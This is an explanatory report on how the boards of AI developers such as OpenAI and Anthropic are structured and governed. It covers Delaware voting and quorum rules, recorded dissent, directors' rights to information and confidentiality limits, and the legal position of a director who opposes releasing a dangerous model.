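# Collective responsibility, dissent and safety reporting on the boards of AI developers

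## How the boards of AI developers are built and what rules bind their directors

A few companies, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, often called frontier AI. Each has a board of directors, a small group that oversees the company and can replace its chief executive. The directors decide as a group and keep most of what they hear confidential. They may also be among the few people outside management who learn that a new model is dangerous. What a director may or must do then depends on corporate law and the company's own documents, as well as some AI statutes and agreements with governments. Most of these rules bind the company or its employees, and only a few bind individual directors.

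### What a board does

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages everyone else. In the 2023 post that introduced its governance structure, Anthropic explained that directors answer to stockholders because stockholders can vote them out and sue them, and because companies often pay directors in stock. Nobody else has the right to elect or remove directors, or to sue them for failing in a duty to the company, even a member of the public who thinks a board has been reckless with an AI model.

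Directors owe fiduciary duties, the kind a person owes when managing something on behalf of others. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Each director owes both duties personally, including one who votes against the majority.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of a PBC must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's offer for Twitter to show how a PBC differs.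 The offer was so far above Twitter's estimated worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, whatever they thought of Musk as an owner. A PBC board could have weighed other considerations. The PBC form therefore gives legal protection to directors who want to hold back a profitable model, but the public has no power to make them do so, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023.

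The rules also depend on which role a person holds:

- A director votes on the board.
- An executive runs the company day to day. At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reported. Some executives are also directors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- A trustee, in Anthropic's case, belongs to a separate body that picks directors, and has no vote on the board.
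- A board observer attends meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote. Observers generally do not owe a director's fiduciary duties, so what binds them is usually a contract.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher (alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), has held three of these positions at two rival companies. He was one of Anthropic's first trustees in 2023. Since September 2026 he has been a director of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and an observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company.

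### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a board of seven votes 4–3 to release a model that the minority thinks is too dangerous.

A majority vote of the board counts as an act of the company, and no director can act for the company alone. Some boards also expect collective responsibility, meaning that all members stand by a decision once the board has made it, even those who opposed it.

Confidentiality rules limit what directors may say outside the boardroom. After a 4–3 vote, they bind the majority and the minority equally, and they cover test results and legal advice as well as the vote.

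Under reporting rules, safety concerns go to a regulator, an attorney general or another public body with power over the company. The rules typically require the company to report, however its board voted. Related laws protect some people who report on their own behalf.

Decision rules, confidentiality rules and reporting rules can easily be confused. A director who loses a vote can still talk about it unless a confidentiality rule or an expectation of collective responsibility prevents that. Even a director bound by confidentiality may be able to go to a regulator, because a statute can override the confidentiality rule. A director who stays away from the regulator because "the board has decided" has mistaken a decision rule for a confidentiality rule, and then for an exception to a reporting rule.

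### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the business. Stokel-Walker writes that under a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. The Foundation's control rests on this power rather than on its stock, of which it has held about a quarter since a restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit has no stockholders to sue its directors, and state attorneys general do most of the policing of charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for a year.

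Fortune (2026) reported in June that nearly every director of the OpenAI Foundation also sits on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. One exception is Zico Kolter, who serves only on the Foundation's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a model's release. The other is Christiano. The Foundation announced him as one of its directors, a member of the SSC and a non-voting observer at the company, so he is not a company director. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

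A director who loses a vote on a safety concern at the company can in principle escalate it to the Foundation, but because the boards overlap, most of the people hearing the appeal will be the ones who won the vote. Kolter and Christiano are the main check on this, and they work mostly through the SSC.

Critics disagree about how the arrangement is likely to fail. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but worries that directors who sit on both boards will be dazzled by the profits. Fried, whose paper on corporate "guardians" Fortune covered, has nearly the opposite concern. He argues that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors, who fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and saw him return within days. Fried does not expect anything drastic soon.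 Aprill's worry is more pressing for a director who is outvoted on safety, because it concerns whether anyone above the company's board would want to step in.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has one board, with an unusual stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as its outside check. The Trust is designed to have five trustees, who hold no equity in the company. Anthropic set it up as a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries, and its aim is the same as the company's. The Trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but carries the power to elect and remove certain directors. Under the 2023 design, that power grew in stages until it covered a majority of the board.

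Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. In July 2026 they added Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, filling one of two vacancies, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The four trustees were then Bernanke, Stubbs, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the Trust.

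The trustees advise Anthropic's leadership, and the company must notify them of certain major actions. Otherwise, they act only by choosing directors. They cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out, and they have no vote on model releases.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the company closed the offering the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October, sets out five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A, which carries one vote per share. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N, which has no vote except where the law requires one, and employees get Class E, which carries a vote on a few matters. The Trust holds the Class T share, and the Founder LLC, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders,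 holds the single Class F share.

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust does not elect. A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. While all seven remain members of the LLC, any four can outvote all other stockholders combined on these matters.

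Press accounts differ on the seven board seats. Stokel-Walker gives the Trust four and the general stockholder vote three. The Associated Press gives a more complicated version:

| Seats | Who fills them |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | The Trust alone |
| 3 | Stockholders in a general vote, where the founders have 50.1% |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal |

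The AP expects the founders to control that committee. Its account is probably right. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that the Trust "generally" has authority over the Class T directors, which allows for such a condition. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chair of its board, also sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is using the exemption for a "controlled company", one where a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. On the AP's account, the Trust alone can remove three directors, one short of a majority. Gadinis similarly told the AP that trustees who disagree with the board would have to go through the effort of removing directors, and might not be able to remove most of them.

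The draft prospectus names six directors. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, traced who had elected each of them before the offering. Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi, an investor. The Trust elected the other three:

- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix and now the lead independent director
- Chris Liddell, a former White House official
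- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis

The fourth Trust seat was empty. Jay Kreps, a software executive, had left it in May 2026, and the draft prospectus lists no successor.

An empty seat changed who could win a vote on Anthropic's board. When Narasimhan joined in April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. They lost that majority when Kreps left the following month, leaving them as three of the six remaining directors. According to loops, the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the offering.

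Stockholders can also change the Trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's designers described a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows over time. loops found no such override in the pre-offering charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. After the S-1 came out, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and the employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is correct, the Trust stays independent as long as at least one of those groups wants it to.

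Founder control is common elsewhere in the industry. Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave its founders shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same kind of shares. The Straits Times noted that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public.

### Where the rules are written

The rules that bind a director of either company are spread across several layers of law and company documents. When two layers conflict, the higher one usually prevails. For example, bylaws cannot override the charter, and the charter cannot override a statute.

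| Document | What it settles for a director | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Voting, fiduciary duties, the PBC balance, duties to report | Courts, at the request of stockholders or a public authority |
| Charter (certificate of incorporation) | Who elects and removes directors, the public purpose | Stockholders |
| Bylaws | Meetings, quorum, how to resign | Stockholders and directors |
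| Governance guidelines | Expected conduct, often including who speaks for the board | The board itself |
| Committee charters | What a committee may see and decide | The board itself |
| Contracts | Confidentiality, investors' rights, the terms of a trust | The parties |
| Agreements with governments | Whatever the company promised | The government that signed |

Most of the upper layers of rules are public. Anyone can read the statutes, and Delaware keeps corporate charters on public file. A company that registers shares for sale must also file its charter and bylaws with the securities regulator, so Anthropic's listing made more of its rules public. The contracts are harder to see. In early October 2026, before the S-1, loops reported that neither the trust agreement nor Anthropic's agreement with its investors was public.

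The most informative public document on OpenAI is its memorandum with California, and the attorney general's office has posted the signed version. OpenAI has also published its Preparedness Framework, under which staff assess a model's risks before release, but that policy governs management, not directors. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

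Statutes and charters determine who wins a vote, but the limits on discussing it afterwards tend to be in guidelines and confidentiality agreements. Only the board or the other party can enforce these, and outsiders often cannot read them, which makes it harder to work out what a dissenting director may do.

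## How a board decision binds the directors who voted against it

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations, so section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* determines when their directors have made a decision. Under its default rules, three directors out of seven can commit a company to something that none of the other four supported. The directors who lost cannot undo the decision or tell staff to ignore it, but they do not have to agree with it, and the statute does not oblige them to defend it.

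### From notice to vote

Every director must have notice of a special meeting. The statute leaves the length of notice to the bylaws, which commonly require a day or two. A director who attends without objecting at the start of the meeting normally loses the right to complain about short notice later.

Enough directors must then attend to make a quorum, which by default is a majority of all board seats, including empty ones. The bylaws can raise that figure, or lower it to no less than a third. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, a Delaware opinion, the last director left on a three-seat board had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Neither act was valid, because a quorum required two directors and he could not avoid that requirement by signing a written consent on his own.

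Once there is a quorum, a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it, unless the charter or bylaws demand more. Because the majority is of those present and not of the votes cast, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. For a board with seven seats, the default rules work out like this:

| Directors present | Votes needed to pass a motion |
| --- | --- |
| 3 or fewer | No quorum, so nothing can pass |
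| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 |

Bylaws that cut the quorum to the legal minimum would let three of the seven meet and two of them carry a motion.

A board can also act without a meeting, but only if every member consents in writing. A single dissenter can therefore block written consent, but the majority can then call a meeting and win the vote there. Refusing to sign does at least mean that the board discusses the decision and keeps minutes.

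A majority can bypass an opponent more easily by delegating a decision to a committee. A Delaware board may give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of its powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or to approve most matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote. On a committee of three, two members make a quorum, and if only two attend, both must agree. Two directors can therefore decide a matter for a board of seven if the board has already delegated it to their committee.

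The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, and Delaware gives nonstock corporations like it more freedom. Their charters may set a quorum below a third or provide for a different form of management. Board observers do not count towards a quorum.

### Anthropic's seven seats

According to a report carried by Boston 25 News, Anthropic's board has three Trust directors, three stockholder directors and a seventh director whom both the Trust and the nominating committee must accept.

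If all seven directors attend and the default rules apply, a motion needs four votes. Of the 35 possible groups of four directors, 33 include someone from each side. The other two consist of the seventh director and either the Trust's three directors or the stockholders' three. If the two sides vote as opposing blocs, the seventh director decides the outcome, so the nominating committee's consent to that appointment is quite valuable.

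Suppose the three stockholder-elected directors want the board to approve a model's release and the Trust's three want to hold it back:

| Who attends | Vote on the release | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven, with the seventh director in favor | 4–3 | Passes |
| All seven, with the seventh director against | 3–4 | Fails |
| Six, with the seventh seat empty | 3–3 | Fails, unless someone can break the tie |
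| Five, with the seventh seat empty and one Trust director away | 3–2 | Passes |
| Three, with the seventh seat empty and all the Trust's directors away | None | No quorum |

These blocs show how directors would divide if they always voted with whoever elected them. Directors owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them, and may well divide differently on a real safety question.

An even split is possible, since the draft prospectus showed one of the Trust's seats as empty. According to loops, the pre-offering charter let the chief executive break a tie only if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Delaware law permits this because a charter may give some directors more votes than others. If the current charter keeps this rule, Dario Amodei would decide a 3–3 vote, and the Trust's directors could stop the release only by not attending, which would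 be hard to reconcile with their duty of care.

All of this assumes that the board gets to vote on the release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such questions. If management can release a model on its own authority, the opponents need a majority to pass a motion stopping it, and a 3–3 tie lets the release go ahead. If management needs the board's approval, the same tie blocks the release, which gives the three directors who oppose it a veto. A rule about which decisions must come to the board could therefore matter more to them than another seat.

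### What recorded dissent does for the dissenter

Delaware's corporation statute specifically protects directors who put their opposition on record, but only in a narrow class of cases. Under section 174, directors who willfully or negligently approve an unlawful dividend or share repurchase are jointly and severally liable, which means the company can recover the whole sum from any one of them. A director who dissented or was absent can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes, either when the decision is made or immediately after learning of it. Under section 174(b), a director who has to pay can claim a contribution from those who voted for the dividend or repurchase.

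The Model Business Corporation Act, a template from the American Bar Association that most states have followed in whole or in part, applies a broader rule. (Delaware is not one of those states.) Its quorum rules are close to Delaware's, as the version in CNMI Law's *Quorum and Voting*, from the Northern Mariana Islands, shows. But section 8.24(d) adds a presumption: a director who is present when the board acts counts as having agreed, unless the director does one of the following:

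- objects at the start of the meeting, or promptly on arrival, to holding it or doing business at it
- has the dissent or abstention entered in the minutes
- delivers written notice of the dissent or abstention to the person chairing the meeting before it ends, or to the company immediately afterwards

In a state that follows the Model Act, directors who sit through a decision in silence are treated as having agreed to it, even if they later claim to have been against it. A director with doubts about a model would therefore need to have a dissent or abstention recorded in the minutes or give written notice of it, and voicing the doubts would not be enough. Neither option is open to a director who voted yes. At Anthropic or OpenAI Group, silence does not automatically count as agreement. However, the statutory protection for directors who record their dissent covers payments such as dividends,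 not the release of a dangerous model, so a recorded dissent from a release would serve only as evidence.

Courts assess liability director by director, so two people who cast the same vote can end up in different positions. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery held a director with expertise in telecommunications finance liable for backing a buyout at an unfair price, but cleared other outside directors who had also approved it. By the same reasoning, an AI safety researcher on a board might be more readily held liable for voting yes than a retired banker would be. A director who votes no is hard to blame for the decision itself, but can still be liable for other failings, such as ignoring later warnings, which falls under a separate duty of oversight.

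Recorded dissent can also weaken the majority's defenses. Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or properly chosen experts. If a dissenter has explained in the minutes why a safety evaluation is unsound, the other directors will find it harder to argue that they relied on it in good faith. This is probably the main legal reason for a dissenter to record the grounds for opposing a release as well as the vote.

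None of these rules requires directors who voted against a decision to support it, in public or in private. The Model Act's procedure for dissent would make little sense if directors had a general duty to agree. A board can still adopt collective responsibility as a policy, and confidentiality limits how a dissenter may express disagreement, but neither obligation comes from these rules.

A UK company usually has a unitary board, on which executives and outside directors sit together and share responsibility for its decisions. Each director still has a statutory duty to exercise independent judgment. Under provision 8 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, when directors have concerns about the running of the board or the company that they cannot resolve, the board should record those concerns in its minutes. A director who thinks management is rushing its safety tests could therefore have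 that noted without waiting for a motion to oppose. The Code binds certain companies listed in London, which must follow its provisions or explain why they have not, and investors largely enforce it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is listed in London.

### How a majority can keep a dissenter uninformed

A director can't explain why an evaluation is unsound without having seen it. The leading Delaware case on withholding information from a director involved Jason Kalisman, a director of Morgans Hotel Group and a founding member of OTK, the company's largest stockholder, which held about 13.9% of the common stock. In March 2013, OTK announced that it would run its own candidates for the board. According to Kalisman, the other directors then revived work on a major deal, and when he asked for information he was told that nothing was in the works.

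On a Friday, the company's lawyer emailed Kalisman, a director, that the board would meet the next day to approve a recapitalization. Within hours he received 462 pages of documents. Under the deal, the company would transfer a Miami Beach hotel and a subsidiary to entities that another director controlled, and those entities might end up with about 32% of the common stock. Kalisman objected to the short notice. A special committee he belonged to then formed a subcommittee of all its other members, and every director except Kalisman voted for the deal.

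Kalisman sued, and the company refused to show him its lawyers' advice. J. Travis Laster (2013), in *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, a ruling of the Delaware Court of Chancery, held that it could not pick and choose which directors saw the advice. A director's right to information is "essentially unfettered", and it extends to legal advice that the board received during the director's term, because all the directors are joint clients of the lawyers. Laster recognized three limits on access to privileged material:

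- **Prior agreement.** The parties can agree in advance to narrow a director's access. Laster left open how far such an agreement can go.
- **An open committee.** The board can form a special committee without the director, provided it does so openly and with the director's knowledge. The committee can hire its own lawyers and keep their advice to itself, at least as far as its work requires.
- **Open conflict.** A board can withhold advice once it and the director are so clearly opposed that the director can no longer reasonably expect to be a client of the board's lawyers.

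The cut-off for Kalisman was the day of the vote. His colleagues had misled him until then, and Laster thought an earlier date would unfairly reward them. The company also argued that Kalisman would misuse the material. Laster replied that fear of a leak is not enough without concrete evidence, since a company can sue a director who breaches his duties.

Wachtell Lipton's *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (2013) presented the dispute as guidance for boards with a dissident member, and a majority can use it that way. The court objected more to the secrecy than to the exclusion. When directors affiliated with CBS's controlling stockholder sought legal advice the company had received, the court granted most of the request but let a special committee keep its exchanges with its own lawyers confidential, the National Law Review reported. Management has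 less power to withhold information than a board majority does. In a 2020 dispute at WeWork's parent company, Chancellor Bouchard held that executives cannot decide on their own to withhold privileged information from a director.

At an AI developer, then, executives who wanted to hide a lawyer's memo about a risky model from a skeptical director would need the support of the board or a committee. Ordinary test results should be even harder to withhold, because Laster's limits on directors' access concern privileged material. A majority could still lawfully form a committee without the skeptic and have it investigate the model with its own lawyers. Kalisman asked for information, but the right to it is of little use to directors who do not know what to ask for.

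He could at least sue over his own injuries, namely the poor notice and his exclusion from the deliberations. To be safe, OTK joined the case as a stockholder to bring the company's claims. A director with no allied stockholder would be in a weaker position. Anthropic's Trust would be the obvious ally for a director it elected.

### How often directors vote no

Boards rarely let researchers read their minutes, so there is little direct evidence about dissent. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a substantial stake. The minutes cover a full year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and record what each person said.

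The working-paper version of Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) covers 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, documented in 4,758 pages. Schwartz-Ziv read and coded every page by hand, checking everything at least twice. For each of 1,037 decisions, she noted whether the outcome matched what the chief executive or management had proposed and whether any director opposed it or abstained. Another 1,422 items were updates that required no decision.

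Averaged across the companies, boards departed from management's proposal in 2.5% of decisions, usually by rejecting only part of it. At least one director dissented in 3.3% of decisions. Boards rejected all or part of a proposal only 1% of the time on business matters, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. Management offered a choice between alternatives in about 1% of cases.

In 63% of meetings, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or voted at least partly against management. Much of the disagreement ended before the vote. In two of the companies, the board thought the chief executive's budget was far too large. One board sent it back for cuts. At the other, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget unchanged. The second board's vote looks like agreement, but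 the discussion in the minutes shows that the directors disagreed.

Eleven state-linked companies are a small and unusual sample. Ministers appointed their directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, and the chief executive could not sit on the board, whereas Dario Amodei sits on Anthropic's. The minutes also omit whatever people settled in private. Still, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach cite interview studies of large public companies that also found directors avoided confronting the chief executive. A vote against a proposal would probably be rare on an AI developer's board, so outsiders should take one seriously and read much less into unanimous approval.

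### Whether boards should stand together

Under collective responsibility, directors who lose a vote have to stand by the result, which is a heavier obligation than any of the voting rules impose. Its defenders usually argue that it improves discussion. People raise half-formed doubts more readily when colleagues will not quote them later, and they change their minds more easily if they have not taken a public position. It also makes clear who is accountable. If the board answers as a body, no director can take credit for the good decisions and disown the bad ones, and management gets one instruction instead of a different one from each director.

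However, a board that presents a united front can hide a warning from the people who most need it. An investor who knew only how the second Israeli board voted would have thought the budget was sound. If the board had been voting on a safety evaluation, the same pressure from a chief executive could have hidden directors' doubts about a dangerous model, and some of the resulting harm would fall on people outside the company.

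The argument from candor is a good reason to keep discussions private, but it does not require directors to vote yes or leave their objections out of the minutes. The argument from accountability is weaker where someone can remove individual directors. Anthropic's Trust and the OpenAI Foundation both have that power, and to use it well they need to know which directors opposed which decisions.

The Trust and the Foundation could learn of a director's dissent from the board minutes, but only if the dissenter insisted on having it recorded. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder inspect the minutes for a proper purpose, such as looking into suspected wrongdoing. The Trust and the Foundation both hold stock, so they should qualify. Since November 2026, anyone who buys a share of Anthropic and has credible grounds for suspicion could also qualify.

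## What a director may say outside the boardroom

Only people with a right to read the board's minutes can see a dissent recorded there. A director who wants anyone else to know about it must speak outside the boardroom, and her legal risk depends on what she says and to whom.

Suppose testers find that a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and a director votes against releasing it. Afterwards she could publish the test results, which are confidential. She could reveal that the board split 4–3 and who argued for what, which would disclose its deliberations. Or she could say that AI companies release models too quickly, a personal opinion she could have formed by reading the news.

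| What she discloses | What restricts her | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test results, finances, legal advice | Duty of loyalty, confidentiality agreements | The company, or a stockholder suing on its behalf |
| Votes and arguments in the boardroom | The board's confidentiality policy, and often the duty of loyalty | The board, and the company if it can show a breach of duty or contract |
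| An opinion based on public facts | Guidelines on who speaks for the company | The board |

The duty of loyalty bars a director from using confidential information or passing it to outsiders for personal gain without the other directors' authorization, according to JD Supra's *Dissident Director Who Harms Corporation To Further Personal Objectives*. Companies often write this rule into their policies. A policy can go further and ban all disclosure, including leaks made out of conscience. If a director has signed the policy, the company can sue her for breaking it. If the majority adopted it over her objection, the company would probably have to rely on the duty of loyalty instead.

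Confidentiality policies restrict what directors may say about board discussions, as does the duty of loyalty where an account of the debate would reveal confidential information. Delaware's corporation statute does not itself make the discussions secret. Even disclosing a vote count can harm the company, because customers who learn that three of seven directors opposed a release may suspect a problem with the model. Lawyers' advice has extra protection because the legal privilege belongs to the company, and one director cannot waive it.

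### Who speaks for the company

The duty of loyalty does not require directors to share the company's opinions, but a one-voice policy usually limits what they may say outside the boardroom. Under such a policy, management, or sometimes the board's chair, speaks for the company, and other directors typically talk to investors or the press only at management's request or with its knowledge. General Motors' board adopted an influential version in 1994.

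Companies usually put these policies in their governance guidelines. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to publish them. Nasdaq does not, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are listed there, publish theirs. Nasdaq does require a public code of conduct that covers directors, so anyone should be able to read Anthropic's code.

A one-voice policy, read literally, limits who may speak for the company and leaves a director free to talk about AI in her own name. Her colleagues may reply that the audience won't distinguish her views from the company's. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2023 over a research paper co-written by Helen Toner, one of its directors. Guidelines mostly state what a board expects of its members, so a director who ignores them is more likely to displease her colleagues than to be sued.

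Listed companies have a further reason to control who talks. Under Regulation FD, a US securities rule, if a director speaking on the company's behalf gives investors or analysts important unpublished information, the company must also make that information public. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential. It has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026. A director who leaks in breach of her duty does not count as acting for the company, but if a stockholder trades on what she said, she and the stockholder may both face insider-trading claims.

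### The dissenter who told an investor too much

*Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, distinguished a director's lawful dissent from his disloyalty. Shocking Technologies was a California start-up that was developing materials to protect electronics from static discharge. It had little revenue and was running out of money. Simon Michael, an investment fund manager, sat on its board on behalf of investors who had supplied about 60% of its capital but could choose only one of its six directors.

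In August 2011 the chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, asked for 1.25 million stock options, twice his award the previous year. Michael objected. He was also seeking a second board seat for his group. After he was rebuffed on the seat and two other directors sided with Kosowsky over the options, Michael concluded that Kosowsky controlled them. He kept pressing for the seat, and in an email to another investor he described a "big Stick" strategy, predicting that Kosowsky would fight the extra seat but give way to keep the company funded. The company's lawyer warned Michael not to talk separately with its strategic investors.

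One of those investors was Littelfuse, which held warrants, or rights to buy stock at a set price. If Littelfuse used them by December 5, the company would receive $3 million. The company apparently had no other plan for raising money. Michael told Paul Dickinson, his contact at Littelfuse, that no other investor was likely to come forward. People involved with the company generally believed that two well-known investors were still interested, so Littelfuse learned from Michael how strong its bargaining position was. He urged Dickinson to use it to get better terms, perhaps including a board seat. Shortly before Littelfuse used the warrants, Michael called Dickinson six times, including three times within four minutes.

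The plan failed. Littelfuse paid the $3 million, then invested another $10 million the following April.

Michael had also criticized the board openly at a stockholders' meeting he called in November, where he said that Kosowsky dominated the directors. Noble did not treat this as disloyal, even though the company disputed much of what Michael said. A majority "may not muzzle a minority board member" because it dislikes her views, and she has considerable freedom to take her concerns to other stockholders.

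Michael breached his duty through his private dealings with Littelfuse. He tried to cut off money that the company needed to survive, and he gave Littelfuse confidential information while it was bargaining with the company. Noble held that disclosing the information was a breach by itself. Michael's hope of improving the company's governance did not excuse him, because he could foresee the harm. Noble accepted that a loyal director may support a policy that hurts the company in the short term for later benefits. That leaves room for a director to argue for delaying a profitable model, provided that she does not leak secrets to force the delay.

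Michael paid some court costs but no damages. In late 2011 Littelfuse was considering investing perhaps another $10–15 million, but it dropped the idea after the stockholders' meeting. Michael's lawful criticism therefore probably cost the company more than his leak, and Noble refused to hold him liable for that criticism. Noble also declined to make Michael pay the company's legal fees, partly because a majority could use the threat of fees to intimidate other dissenters.

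The court vacated the ruling on May 29, 2015, according to a later update to *No damages proven for breach of fiduciary duty by director* (2012), a commentary on the case. The court acted under Rule 60, which allows it to relieve a party from a judgment. Later courts need not follow the ruling, but Noble based it on older cases about loyalty, and another judge could well reason the same way.

The ruling on Michael would be a weaker guide for a director who reveals a danger. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* points out that Michael's information did not concern any wrongdoing, which limits the ruling as a precedent. Michael also wanted more power for himself and spoke to someone on the other side of a negotiation. A director who showed an independent safety researcher a hidden test result might differ from him on all three points. But Noble wrote that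 internal disagreement "will not generally allow a dissident to release confidential corporate information". The director would have to persuade a court that her case fell outside that rule, unless she went to a regulator under a law that protected her.

### Telling the body that appointed the director

The Race to the Bottom's *The Fiduciary Limits on "Special Interest" Directors* stresses that a director elected by one stockholder cannot simply act as its agent, because she owes duties to all the stockholders. Delaware courts nevertheless let some directors share board information with whoever put them on the board. In the dispute over Jason Kalisman's exclusion from his board's discussions, Laster wrote that when a director is understood to represent a stockholder, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director.

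In 2024, the same court applied a limit in a case about Illumina, a gene-sequencing company. Funds run by the investor Carl Icahn had nominated a director, who won a contested stockholder vote. The funds then used privileged material from him in a lawsuit. The court struck out the material because the funds had neither a contractual right to a board seat nor enough votes to fill one by themselves. A director can also share information with a stockholder she controls or owes fiduciary duties to, but the Illumina director neither controlled the funds nor owed them such duties.

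Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks much more like a stockholder entitled to the information. Its Class T share lets it fill three seats on its own, so those directors have a good argument for telling the trustees about a disputed safety evaluation. The trustees would have to keep what they learned confidential, and they have less reason than an ordinary investor to misuse it because they hold no equity in Anthropic. The argument is less clear for the seventh director, whose appointment also needs the nominating committee's consent, and weaker still for the three directors elected by stockholders in a general vote. The trust agreement could widen or narrow what any of these directors may tell the trustees.

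A director who tells the trustees that management ignored a warning gives them a reason to act, but not permission to publish the information.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, so a company director has a strong argument for sharing information with the Foundation. Most of the directors sit on both boards anyway. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano attend the company's board meetings only as observers, so what they may do with the board papers probably depends on the terms on which the company admitted them.

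However, attending board meetings does not by itself entitle someone to all of a company's confidential information. Dickinson was an observer on Shocking's board, but Michael still had no right to tell him how weak the company's bargaining position was. If the OpenAI Foundation and the company were negotiating against each other, or were likely to go to court over a halted release, the company would have better grounds for withholding its legal advice from the Foundation's representatives.

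### What a board can do to a director who talks

The mildest sanction is censure, a resolution in which the board formally disapproves of what a director did. She keeps her vote and her access to papers, but censure may damage her reputation. Removal from a committee can be more serious. A majority of the board can usually change a committee's membership, and a director removed from a safety committee may no longer receive test results routinely, although she keeps the right to ask for them.

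The board can also decline to renominate her. That is effective against a director who needs the votes of ordinary stockholders, but not against one whom Anthropic's Trust can elect alone.

The company can also go to court. An injunction, an order to stop disclosing information, does little once the information is out, and the company did not get one in Michael's case. To win damages, the company must show how much it lost from the disclosure, though courts tolerate some imprecision when a director has been disloyal. Most Delaware charters protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but the law does not let charters extend that protection to disloyalty. A director who leaks a dangerous test result could therefore face a greater risk of paying damages than colleagues who carelessly approved the model's release.

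A Delaware board generally cannot remove one of its own members, because that power belongs to the stockholders. A nonprofit without stockholders can give its directors that power, and OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as a director when it fired him as chief executive in 2023.

| Who the director is | Who can remove her |
| --- | --- |
| One of the three directors the Trust elects alone at Anthropic | The Trust |
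| One of the three directors elected in Anthropic's general vote | Stockholders, where the founders have 50.1% |
| Anthropic's seventh director | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent |
| A director of OpenAI Group PBC | The OpenAI Foundation |
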